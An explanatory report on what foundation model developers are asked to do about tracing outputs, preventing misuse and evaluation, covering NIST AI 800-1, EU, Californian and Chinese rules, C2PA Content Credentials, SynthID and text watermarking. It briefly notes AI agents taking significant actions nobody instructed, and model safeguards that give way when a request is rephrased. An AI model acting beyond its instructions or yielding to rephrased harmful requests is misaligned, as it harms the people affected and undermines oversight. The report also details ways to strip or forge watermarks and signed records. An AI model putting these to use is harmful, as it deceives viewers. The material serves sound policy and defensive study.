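# Tracing outputs, preventing misuse and continuous evaluation: what foundation model developers are asked to do, and what they do

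## What developers are asked to do, and by whom

A foundation model is an AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks, such as writing text, generating images or finding faults in software. The organisation that trains it is its developer. Since 2023 governments and standards bodies have listed what a developer should do before and after it lets others use such a model. Most of their recommendations concern marking and tracing what the model produces, preventing people from using it to cause harm, or evaluating it repeatedly. European law covers the same subjects but calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model" and a developer a "provider", a term that also includes firms building a product on somebody else's model.

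### From the developer to the viewer

A developer seldom deals directly with the people its model affects. For example, a developer might train an image model and sell access to it through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the developer's servers. A small firm builds a photo app on the API. A user of the app generates a picture of a flooded bridge from a typed description and posts it on a social network, where several thousand people see it and some believe the bridge is flooded. If the user is a local news site illustrating a story, it is a deployer, meaning that it uses an AI system in its own work or publications.

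Some developers instead publish their model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The app firm can then download the model from a hosting platform, a site that distributes models, and run it on its own computers. In that case the developer never sees the request for a flooded bridge and cannot refuse it.

Each party therefore knows something different. The developer knows how it trained the model, the app firm knows its customers, and the social network knows how far the picture has spread. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute usually known as NIST AI 800-1, suggests tasks for eight kinds of participant besides the developer, from the cloud companies that rent out computing power to members of the public. Hosting platforms, for instance, can prohibit misuse in their terms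 of service and report evidence of it. A social network that hosts no models can still share what it learns from the outputs posted there.

### Four questions about one picture

People use the word "traceability" for at least four questions about the flooded bridge, and no single practice answers them all.

A mark is a machine-readable signal that AI made or altered content such as a picture. In a picture, the mark can be in the information attached to the file or in the pixels themselves, where it is called a watermark. A label tells people the same thing in a form they can see or hear. Software called a detector looks for the mark, and finding one is evidence that AI made or altered the picture. A missing mark is only weak evidence that AI wasn't involved, because the picture may have come from an AI system that adds no marks, or its mark may have been lost.

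A mark has to be specific to show which system made a piece of content. Content Credentials, which are signed records that travel with a file under an open industry standard, can include the name of the software that produced it. A developer's own watermark identifies that developer if other companies do not use the same one. Either method may identify a photo app but not the model it runs on, or the model but not the app.

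Logs link a picture to the account that requested it. The developer's log records that the request came from the photo app, and the app firm's log records which customer typed it, so an investigator may need both. Companies have good reason to keep this information out of the picture file, because including the maker's identity would expose people who share pictures they made.

To trace the image of the bridge to a model and its training data, the developer needs a register of model versions and documentation of the data. The register can show which release was running on the afternoon the image was generated. The documentation describes the collections of images used in training, but it does not identify which photographs influenced this particular bridge.

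Marks and logs cannot replace each other, because viewers of the social network need the marks to avoid being misled and the police need the logs to find a lead.

### NIST's guidelines on misuse

The most comprehensive US federal document on the second group of practices, preventing harm, is NIST AI 800-1, from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's AI Safety Institute, which worked on advanced models, published the first version, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), in July 2024 and the second in January 2025.

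The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance covers only "dual-use" models. The institute took its definition from an executive order of President Biden, which describes a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards. The harms covered include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, sexual images of children, and intimate images of real people made without their consent. The guidance does not cover accidents or smaller specialised models, although the institute acknowledged that people can misuse those models too.

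The guidelines have seven objectives. Under each, the institute listed practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and documents that would show whether a developer had done so.

1. Identify potential misuse risk. Before training, the developer forecasts what the model will be able to do, largely from similar models already in use. It then writes "threat profiles" that set out who might misuse the model, for what, and by which steps.
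2. Plan to manage that risk, by matching each expected capability with protective measures and by setting aside the time and staff they need.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary. This covers outside intruders and the developer's own employees.
4. Measure the risk, by testing dangerous capabilities and by paying or inviting "red teams" to attack the safeguards as an adversary would.
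5. Mitigate the risk before deployment, and change or delay the release if the remaining risk is too high.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse, with channels for reports and legal protection for outside researchers who probe the model in good faith.
7. Disclose how all this is done, through regular public reports and the sharing of confirmed incidents.

None of the seven objectives covers marking or labelling outputs, so a developer could follow the guidelines completely and still release an image model whose pictures carry no sign of their origin. Only the monitoring objective relates to tracing, because a developer has to know which account sent the requests to suspend an abusive customer.

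The developer also decides how much risk is too much. The institute referred throughout to the organisation's own "risk tolerances" and set no level of risk at which a release must stop. It did recommend that developers consider a "margin of safety", a buffer between the risk they estimate before release and the risk the model may pose in use, because attackers keep learning after the pre-release tests are done.

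### Marginal risk

The guidelines apply to marginal risk, the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces beyond the risk existing tools already create. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how large it would be.

If forgers using ordinary editing software produce ten convincing disaster pictures a month, and the photo app raises that to forty, the app's marginal contribution is thirty a month. Beyond this count, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to consider whether a model makes malicious work cheaper, more frequent or more effective, how many people would want to do it, and what obstacles they would face. For a biological weapon, the obstacles include obtaining laboratories and materials, which no language model supplies.

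The argument for this approach is strong. Without a baseline, a developer would have to answer for every fact in its model that is also in a library, and withholding a model does little good if an equally useful one is free to download. But the result depends heavily on what the baseline includes, and the institute included "existing models" among the alternatives to be counted. Suppose a second company releases a slightly better image model and the monthly total rises from forty to forty-five. Against a baseline that includes the first app, the new model adds only five. Ten such releases could together cause a large harm, even though each developer had reported only a small increase. The institute's advice to revise estimates as conditions change helps somewhat, but each developer still chooses its own starting point, and nobody is responsible for adding up the increases.

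### Seven admitted difficulties

The institute acknowledged that no one knew how to do most of this well. Its draft lists seven difficulties, several of which are fundamental problems for the objectives.

Foundation models are general-purpose, so nobody can foresee every use. Their capabilities are also hard to predict. More data, computing power or parameters usually improve performance, but their effect on any particular dangerous skill is uncertain. A developer who writes threat profiles before training, as the first objective requires, is therefore partly guessing.

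Misuse risk is also hard to measure. Testers cannot easily imitate a malicious actor's resources and patience, and a fully realistic test may be unethical or dangerous, since it could mean making a volatile substance or an intimate image. Results from one task may not carry over to another. The institute gave the example of a cheap early test that suggests a dangerous capability, which is then not confirmed under more rigorous conditions. The knowledge needed to judge a biological or chemical risk is scarce and sometimes closely guarded, so a company may have no one who can design the test.

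The model is only one part of the risk, because causing harm usually takes a chain of tasks and the model helps with only some of them. Controls on physical materials may matter more than anything the developer does. Safeguards are also often brittle. A model trained to decline a harmful request will often comply once the user rephrases it, and there are few methods for judging whether a safeguard works well enough under real conditions.

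The institute said in a footnote that where the science falls short, following the practices may bring a developer closer to an objective without fully meeting it. This makes compliance hard to judge from outside, and a company can document every recommended step and still not know whether its model is safe to release.

### What critics asked for, and what changed

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft of NIST's guidelines, according to the agency's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Commenters included trade associations, think tanks and researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, who submitted Schuett, Williams and colleagues' *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

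Few objections were to the idea of such guidelines. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, welcomed the draft as a first step towards voluntary best practices and particularly praised its frankness about the difficulties. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, made more specific complaints in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It wanted the institute to separate predictable risks, such as those of drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots. It also asked for attention to systems of several interacting agents, through which one misuse can cascade, and for a mechanism to report incidents after deployment. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked in its response to the first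 draft for objectives that cover a model's life from the assessment before training to the analysis after an incident.

NIST listed five main changes in the second draft. It added an appendix on measurement methods, and two more that apply the guidelines to chemical and biological risk and to cybersecurity. It also put more weight on marginal risk, adapted the text for developers of open models, and added material on hosting platforms, app makers and the rest of the supply chain.

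The institute met only some of the requests. It kept seven objectives and added a diagram that places them around the model's lifecycle, which partly meets IAPS's request. The second draft recommends that developers share verified reports of misuse with incident databases and with one another, but it lets each developer define which events to report. No practice under the seven objectives deals with cascades through networks of agents. This omission seems more serious in late 2026, when developers sell thousands of agents, than it did at the time. Supporters of open models were more satisfied. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

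The second draft of NIST AI 800-1 drew further comments. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, approved of the added detail on timing and the supply chain and proposed five more changes, the first of which concerned risk thresholds. The guidelines are weakest on this point because they let each company set its own risk tolerance. Two developers can therefore measure the same risk, make opposite decisions about release, and both be following the guidelines.

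### A draft without a final version

NIST AI 800-1 is a voluntary guideline that NIST has neither finalised nor replaced. The institute released the second draft on 15 January 2025, with comments open until 15 March. The AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal* recounts that President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 five days after the release. The institute had taken its definition of a dual-use model and part of its mandate from that order. NIST still listed the second version as a current draft on 2 March 2026, and in early December 2026 its announcements for the centre that succeeded the institute included no final version.

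In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence" across the federal government. American documents from the autumn of 2026 therefore use "SI" to mean AI in general. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) covers the order's effects at NASA.

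The centre's work changed along with its name. According to the mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre will evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assess foreign competitors' systems, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The draft NIST AI 800-1 also focused on weapons and cyberattacks, but it covered sexual imagery too, which is not on the centre's list.

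The centre is also small and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will politicise its findings, while others expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of plans to transfer three senior officials. The Associated Press also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why its safety reports on certain systems no longer appeared.

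Guidance has nevertheless continued, mostly on evaluation. The centre issued a draft on automated tests of language models, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with comments due by March 2026. In November it issued NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the improvement a model makes to what a person can accomplish, so this draft addresses the measurement problem central to marginal risk. In October the centre and two security agencies had issued NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for cases in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, a definition that excludes misuse. The most recent federal advice on malicious customers is still the draft of January 2025.

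### The other instruments

NIST AI 800-1 is one of many texts, and the others distribute the three groups of practices quite differently. NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework came first. NIST finalised the framework's supplement for generative AI on 26 July 2024, in the batch of documents summarised in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A separate NIST report, AI 100-4, covers synthetic content. Its draft, described in Tech Policy Press' *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*, was an overview of technical approaches to what NIST calls digital content transparency.

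| Instrument | Issuer and date | Force | Marking and tracing | Preventing misuse | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, January 2023 | Voluntary | Training data only | In general terms | Yes |
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | NIST, July 2024 | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI 100-4, on synthetic content | NIST, November 2024 | Voluntary | Yes | Sexual imagery | Of marks and detectors |
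| AI 800-1, second draft | NIST, January 2025 | Voluntary | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act | European Union, 2024 | Binding | Yes | For the most capable models | For the most capable models |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Commission, July 2025 | Voluntary way to show compliance | Model and data records | Yes | Yes |
| Code of practice on marking and labelling | European Commission, first draft December 2025 | Voluntary way to show compliance | Yes | No | Of marks and detectors |
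| AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | California, September 2024 | Binding | Yes | No | No |
| Training data transparency law (AB 2013) | California, September 2024 | Binding | Training data only | No | No |
| Frontier AI law (SB 53) | California, September 2025 | Binding | No | Through a published framework | Through a published framework |
| Labelling measures | China, four agencies, March 2025 | Binding | Yes | No | No |
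| Hiroshima Process code of conduct | G7, October 2023 | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nearly everything the US federal government asks of developers in this field is voluntary. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) described the order of 2 June 2026 as setting up "voluntary" federal oversight (quotation marks in the original). In September the president asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and ABC News noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor the result. Binding rules come from the European Union, California and China.

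They also apply to different companies in the chain. Under the EU's Act, the provider of the generating system, which may be the small app firm, has to mark the picture of the flooded bridge, while a deployer who publishes a deceptive picture has to label it. China's measures also cover the social network, which must check uploaded files for marks and warn its users. The binding duties to evaluate models and prevent misuse apply only at a much larger scale. The EU limits them to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes above a certain amount of training computation, and the fullest duties under California's SB 53 fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A modest image generator like the one behind the photo app would probably have to mark its pictures in all three places, but none of these laws would require its developer to test what a malicious customer could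 do with it.

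## Signed metadata and watermarks in images, audio and video

Signed metadata attached to an image, audio or video file holds far more information than a watermark, which holds very little. But people often remove the metadata by accident when they edit or share the file, whereas a watermark usually remains.

The main standard for such records, Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Microsoft helped to found this industry body, whose members include Adobe, Google, Meta and Amazon. Both AI systems and cameras can use the standard. Leica sold the first consumer camera with the feature in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

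### How a Content Credential works

Suppose the developer whose model made the picture of the flooded bridge signs all its output. Once the picture is finished, the developer's software takes five steps.

1. It writes "assertions", which are statements about the file. Two are compulsory, as C2PA (2025) explains in a white paper: a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and the binding described in the next step. A further field can state that the picture came from a trained model.
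2. It computes a hash of the file, a short string of characters derived from the data, and puts it in the record. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, so the record fits only this file. C2PA's term for this is a "hard binding".
3. It lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with the developer's private key, a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
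4. It adds a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms whose key this is. It can also request a time stamp from a separate authority, as evidence that the file existed at that moment.
5. It embeds the whole record in the image file. For formats with no room for a record, it can store the record elsewhere.

The reader's software, called a validator, then recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record to detect changes to the picture. It also checks the signature, which would reveal any changes to the record. Finally, it checks whether the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list, and shows the reader the signer's name and statements.

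A file can accumulate records as it is edited. If a designer adds rain to the bridge in an editor that supports the standard, the editor writes a new record and keeps the earlier one inside it as an "ingredient". The earlier picture is usually no longer available, so nobody can recompute its hash. C2PA therefore has the editor check the earlier record when the designer opens the picture, and save the result of that check.

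### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature from a trusted signer shows that the signer made the attached statements about the file, and that nobody has since altered the parts the hash covers. It does not show that the statements are true. For example, a photographer could stage a flood and sign the picture with a valid record.

The record does not have to mention AI either. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images and put an invisible watermark in each. They then signed the images with a record that described an edit in a photo program and omitted the field for AI origin, as the specification permits. Every file had both a valid signature and a watermark showing that AI had made it. The public Content Credentials checking site showed one of the images, which the researchers had submitted,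 as human-edited. The site warned that it didn't recognise the signer, because the researchers had issued their own certificate, but a certificate from a trusted authority would have removed the warning.

A test that checked both signals together classified all 3,500 files correctly, although the researchers had prepared the files themselves and used only one kind of watermark. They knew of no working service that compared the two signals.

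Someone can also discredit a real photograph using only true information. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) described an attacker who uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine picture. The tool correctly records that AI modified the picture, and a website that shows only that record makes a real event look fake. The researchers recommended showing viewers where the edit is, with a thumbnail of the original.

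### Faults in the standard

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the signatures provide even the limited guarantee that C2PA claims for them. The team, which included a researcher at the US National Security Agency, modelled the protocols mathematically and tested several validators. It found serious faults in how the standard uses cryptography, though it did not dispute the underlying cryptography itself.

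A photographer, Adam Horshack, showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, one of Adobe's validators still reported the signature as valid. Another validator reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional.

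The recorded time and location of a signed picture can also be falsified. The team replaced the time stamp on one picture without breaking the signature, because nothing in the signed data refers to the stamp. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores a photograph's location in a part of the file that the hash does not cover. The team could therefore insert a false location, and a validator certified under C2PA's programme displayed it.

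Records can also become invalid with age. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, includes an example of a signed photograph whose record stays valid indefinitely because it has a trusted time stamp. Without one, a record becomes invalid when the signing certificate expires. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, though the file had not changed.

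C2PA fixed some of these problems in version 2.3 of its standard, from January 2026, which adopted several of the team's suggestions. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the rest. Young and colleagues regard C2PA's certification programme as a foundation for trust because it now sets security levels for signing certificates, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that it certified products without technical review. Microsoft has an interest in the standard's success, and the Nikon case supports the critics.

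These faults matter more for proving that a photograph is real than for disclosing that a picture is generated. To pass a generated image off as a photograph, a forger needs a camera's signature, and a camera is hard to secure once it is in its owner's hands. The developer of an image model signs on its own servers, where Young and colleagues consider the keys well protected. The developer's main problem is that anyone can delete the entire record, and C2PA offers no protection against this.

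### How a media watermark works

A watermark in the pixels does not depend on the file's metadata. The most widely documented system, Google DeepMind's SynthID, had marked more than ten billion images and video frames when *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) described it.

SynthID uses two neural networks. The encoder adds a watermark to a finished picture by changing its pixels by amounts too small to see. The decoder scores any picture for the presence of the watermark, without needing the original. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image model. Other methods add the watermark during generation, which can avoid any loss of quality but ties the watermark to one model.

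Google trains the networks together. In simplified form, training looks for the encoder *f* and decoder *g* that minimise

E[ ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1) ], subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε.

*x* is a picture, *f*(*x*) is its marked copy, and τ is a random everyday change, such as a crop or a colour filter. E means the average over many pictures and changes, and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the decoder for missing a mark in an altered picture, and the second for reporting a mark that isn't there. The condition keeps *d*, the visible difference between the picture and its marked copy, below a small limit ε. After training, the engineers test pictures they know to be unmarked and use the results to choose the score that counts as a detection.

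A watermark can also carry a payload, a string of bits that might identify the model or the customer. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners holds 136 bits, which is enough for an identifier but far too little for a signed record.

Google's audio version works similarly. The software converts the sound into a spectrogram, an image of which frequencies are present at each moment, adds the mark to that image and converts the result back into sound.

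Watermark designers have to balance invisibility, capacity and durability. A stronger pattern survives more damage, but people may notice it, and a longer payload is harder to recover intact. In Google's tests, almost all marks from StegaStamp, an academic system, survived noise and compression, but they left the most visible flaws of any system Gowal and colleagues compared. Another system, WAM, did well in several categories, but with a payload of only 32 bits. Logos, line drawings and black-and-white images offer few places to hide a pattern, so a developer may decide to leave some of them unmarked.

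Gowal and colleagues tested how well watermarks survive editing by applying 30 ordinary edits to 10,000 photographs. SynthID's partner version detected 99.98% of watermarked images, compared with 90.62% for the next best system, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images. At the strongest settings of each edit, the detection rates were 99.72% and 83.37%.

Reading the payload is harder than detecting the mark. The decoder recovered 99.59% of the bits on average, but if errors in the 136 bits were independent, it would read the whole payload correctly only about 57% of the time. The true figure is likely higher because errors probably cluster in a few badly damaged pictures. Even so, a developer that needs an exact identifier has to use some of the bits for redundancy.

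### One picture from export to upload

If the developer adds both a watermark and signed metadata to the image of the flooded bridge, the two signals fare very differently on its way to the social network. The watermark has to go in first, because changing the pixels after computing the hash would invalidate the signed record.

| Step | Signed record | Watermark | What a checker can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
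| Export from the photo app | Valid | Readable | Who signed the file, what they stated, and that the file is unchanged |
| Crop in an editor that does not support the standard | Missing, or no longer matches the file | Readable | That the picture came from the developer's system |
| Screenshot of the cropped picture | Missing | Usually readable | The same |
| Upload to the social network | Missing | Usually readable | The same |

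An editor that supports Content Credentials would record the crop and sign the new version, but the screenshot would remove that record too, because a screenshot is a new file that contains only what was on the screen. The network would probably have discarded the record anyway, since most upload systems re-encode pictures and drop the metadata.

Nemecek and colleagues tested whether a watermark survives common edits, using Pixel Seal, a system from Meta that hides 256 bits in an image. They compressed each of 500 images, cropped 10% and enlarged the rest, or imitated a screenshot by shrinking, compressing and enlarging the image. In every case the decoder recovered at least 90% of the bits, well above the 75% required for a detection. If the bits read from an unmarked picture behaved like fair coin tosses, the chance of 75% of them matching by luck would be less than one in a trillion. Gowal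 and colleagues warn that they do not, which is why Google measures false positives on real pictures.

The researchers applied each change separately, but the bridge image undergoes all of them, and combined changes damage watermarks much more. In Google's test of combined edits at their strongest, SynthID still detected 98% of marks, while the other systems detected between about 4% and 56%. Whether the mark is still detectable when the image reaches the social network therefore depends heavily on which watermark the developer chose.

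The watermark can also help recover the lost record. If the developer keeps a copy in a database, the watermark's payload can serve as the key for finding it. C2PA calls the result a "durable" Content Credential. Software can also find the copy by computing a fingerprint, which is a compact description of the picture's appearance, and comparing it with a database. This requires no change to the picture, but two similar pictures can have the same fingerprint, and false matches increase as the database grows. C2PA recommends that a person review any match.

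A recovered record is weaker evidence than one that is still attached. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from a signed record, a watermark and a fingerprint, and found only 20 that justified high confidence. In all 20, the file's hash matched the record. Cropping a picture or taking a screenshot of it breaks that match. The watermark can still lead back to the original picture of the bridge, but no one can confirm that the picture on the social network shows the same thing. Young and colleagues advise developers of public checking tools to consider displaying only high-confidence results. This would protect viewers from misleading answers, but it would also hide the watermark result for screenshots, where it is most useful.

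### Removal and forgery

Ordinary edits are a much easier test of a watermark than deliberate attacks. *MarkNull* (2026) describes an attempt to remove SynthID from 20 images made with Google's Imagen 3, using Google's Gemini assistant to check whether the mark remained. SynthID withstood one type of attack and failed against more advanced ones. Twenty images are too few for a reliable failure rate, but the result fits earlier research. Young and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which researchers removed other watermarks from images and speech almost completely, with little loss of quality.

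Gowal and colleagues at Google wrote that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. Part of their defence is to limit access to the decoder, because an attacker who can query it freely can keep altering a picture until the watermark disappears. This restriction conflicts with the public's need for detectors.

California's AI Transparency Act requires disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues responded that novices can easily remove visible marks and that skilled attackers can remove even the best invisible ones.

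In the opposite attack, forgery, somebody adds a watermark to a genuine photograph so that people dismiss it as AI-generated. To make this harder, Google trains SynthID to fit its pattern to each picture, so that a pattern copied from one image should not work on another. Gowal and colleagues also suggest accepting a watermark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint, which would be much harder to forge. The Nikon case shows that signed records can be forged in practice, but one case is not enough to estimate how often forgery succeeds.

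### Two layers in the EU code

Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann chaired the working groups behind the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Its first part helps providers meet the AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content. Under the Act, marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance.

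The drafters concluded that in most cases, especially for content that can spread online, no single technique meets all four requirements, as the flooded bridge example shows. Any validator can read a signed record, but the record is easily lost. A watermark lasts longer, but it needs its own decoder and can hold little detail. Signatories therefore commit to marking images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata, which records whether AI generated or manipulated the content, and an imperceptible watermark. The firm behind the photo app may rely on a watermark applied by the model's developer, but it remains responsible for the result.

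The code allows a single layer for some closed products. The AI system must be part of a physical product, its output must be mainly instructive, and technical measures must stop the output from leaving the product. A training simulator that cannot export its images might qualify. Plain text also needs only one layer, because it cannot carry metadata. In future, a provider may use one technique for other content too, if it can prove that the technique performs at least as well. Until recognised benchmarks exist, the code accepts documented internal tests, which the authorities can review.

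Under the code, signatories must keep their signing keys confidential except where the setting does not allow it, for example when the AI system runs on a customer's own computer. The exception is realistic, but it weakens the first layer. Young and colleagues consider signatures from such machines much less trustworthy than those from a company's servers.

Fingerprinting and logging are optional under the code and are not sufficient on their own. They can help a provider recognise its own output after somebody has removed the marks.

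A separate measure protects existing metadata. Suppose a user uploads the signed picture of the bridge to a second company's AI tool and asks for a night-time version. The second company must make its best efforts to keep the original metadata, as far as this is technically feasible and the metadata follows an open standard. Signatories must also forbid customers to remove or tamper with metadata marks, except for purposes such as security audits and research. Providers of open-source systems need only draw users' attention to the practice. No signatory may sell or promote tools meant to defeat the marks.

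Signatories that run social networks or search engines are only "encouraged" to preserve metadata, so the code is weakest at the step where a file is most likely to lose it.

The code also encourages providers to record the name of the AI system, the company and the time, and permits them to add the model's version. For edited pictures, it recommends recording the type of edit, such as the removal of an object. This would help when an attacker makes a trivial change to a genuine photograph to discredit it, but only if providers choose to record this information and websites display it.

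### The privacy objection

WITNESS, an organisation that helps people document human rights abuses on video, has long argued that provenance systems should show how a piece of media was made without revealing who made it. A person who films police violence may be in danger if the file contains a name or location.

C2PA's core standard leaves out personal identity, although extensions can add it. Privacy is also the reason for two features that Golaszewski and colleagues criticised. C2PA leaves part of the file outside the hash so that people can remove details such as their location, and it made revocation checks optional because they can disclose information about the person checking. The critics proposed replacements for both features that they believe would protect privacy without allowing forgery.

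The EU code requires very little information. The compulsory metadata must show only whether AI generated or manipulated the content, and providers should leave privacy-sensitive details out of any information they add. If such details are strictly necessary or the user requests them, they must comply with data protection law and preferably go in a separate field. Providers that choose fingerprinting or logging must limit it to outputs, give users control over what is stored, and delete the logs once they have served their purpose. The code does not impose a general duty to keep users' prompts.

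This addresses the concern about names well, at least for AI-generated content, but it does less for people whose cameras cannot sign media. In *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025), WITNESS considered a future split between content with and without provenance. Young and colleagues expect that viewers may grow more sceptical of unsigned media as signed media becomes common, which could harm witnesses to atrocities who have no access to the technology. C2PA begins with "Maybe" when answering whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials.

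### OpenAI's two layers

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), a post of 19 May, describes a large commercial example of the two-layer approach. OpenAI had been attaching Content Credentials to its images since 2024. In May, through a partnership with its competitor Google, it added SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. A photo app built on that API would therefore receive watermarked images without having to develop its own watermark.

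Two rival developers now use SynthID, so a detector also has to determine whose mark it has found. OpenAI released a preview of a public tool that looks for Content Credentials and SynthID marks from OpenAI's own systems. At launch, it could not identify other companies' output. If the tool finds neither signal, the result is inconclusive. OpenAI gave no error rates in the post.

On 31 July OpenAI extended SynthID to supported audio from ChatGPT and the API. The public tool also began to accept audio files, and other organisations could build the check into their own software. On 5 October the company announced an extension to text in the EU, to comply with the AI Act.

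## Watermarks in generated text

A developer can watermark plain text through the choice of words. This is possible because a language model usually has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence, and software picks one of them at random. Plain text has no pixels to alter and no place for a signed record, so someone who copies a paragraph from a chat window into an email takes only the words. A developer could also hide invisible characters among the words, but anyone who inspects the text can find and delete them.

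### How a model picks the next word

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a typical vocabulary has 50,000 of them or more. Suppose a model is writing a news item about the flooded bridge and has got as far as "After the storm, the bridge was". The network gives every token *k* in the vocabulary a score *l*ₖ, called a logit, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

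*p*ₖ = exp(*l*ₖ/τ) / Σᵢ exp(*l*ᵢ/τ).

The setting τ is the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a temperature near zero makes the most likely token almost certain to be chosen. If "closed" and "shut" each have a probability of 50% and every other token has almost none, the software uses a random number to pick one of the two, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

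The watermarks described here work at this last stage and do not change the network or its training. Some change the probabilities before the draw, while others replace only the random number used in it.

### Favouring a secret list of words

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known way of changing the probabilities. Before each draw, the software does the following:

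1. It computes a hash of the previous token and uses it to start a random number generator. If the details of this calculation are secret, outsiders cannot repeat it.
2. With that generator it splits the vocabulary into a "green list", which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a "red list" of the rest.
3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It converts the logits to probabilities and draws a token as usual.

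The lists change with every token, so "closed" might be green after "was" and red after "road". If "closed" is green, "shut" is red and δ is 2, the probability of "closed" rises from 50% to about 88%.

The detector does not need the model. It rebuilds the green list for each position in a text of *T* tokens, counts the green tokens *G*, and compares the count with what chance would give:

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

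The statistic *z* measures how many standard deviations the number of green tokens is above the number expected by chance. In one example from the paper, with γ at 0.25, a 36-token passage contained 28 green tokens, while a human-written passage of that length would contain about 9. Its *z* was above 7, which unmarked text would reach less than once in a trillion tries.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested their watermark on about 500 passages of 200 tokens generated by a small language model, OPT-1.3B. They detected 98.4% of the passages at a threshold of *z* = 4, which about three in 100,000 unmarked passages should exceed. Most of the passages they missed were ones where the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reproducing something close to memorised human text.

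Watermarking this way changes the model's word probabilities, which can make the text worse. After "Barack", a model may give "Obama" a 99% probability. If "Obama" is red and the other 1% is all green, the boost raises the chance of some other word to about 7%. A smaller δ would change the probabilities less but also weaken the watermark.

### Replacing the source of randomness

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI while on leave, found a way to avoid this drawback. He explained in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022 that the software can keep the model's probabilities unchanged and use a pseudorandom function to draw each token. The function's output looks random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can recalculate it later.

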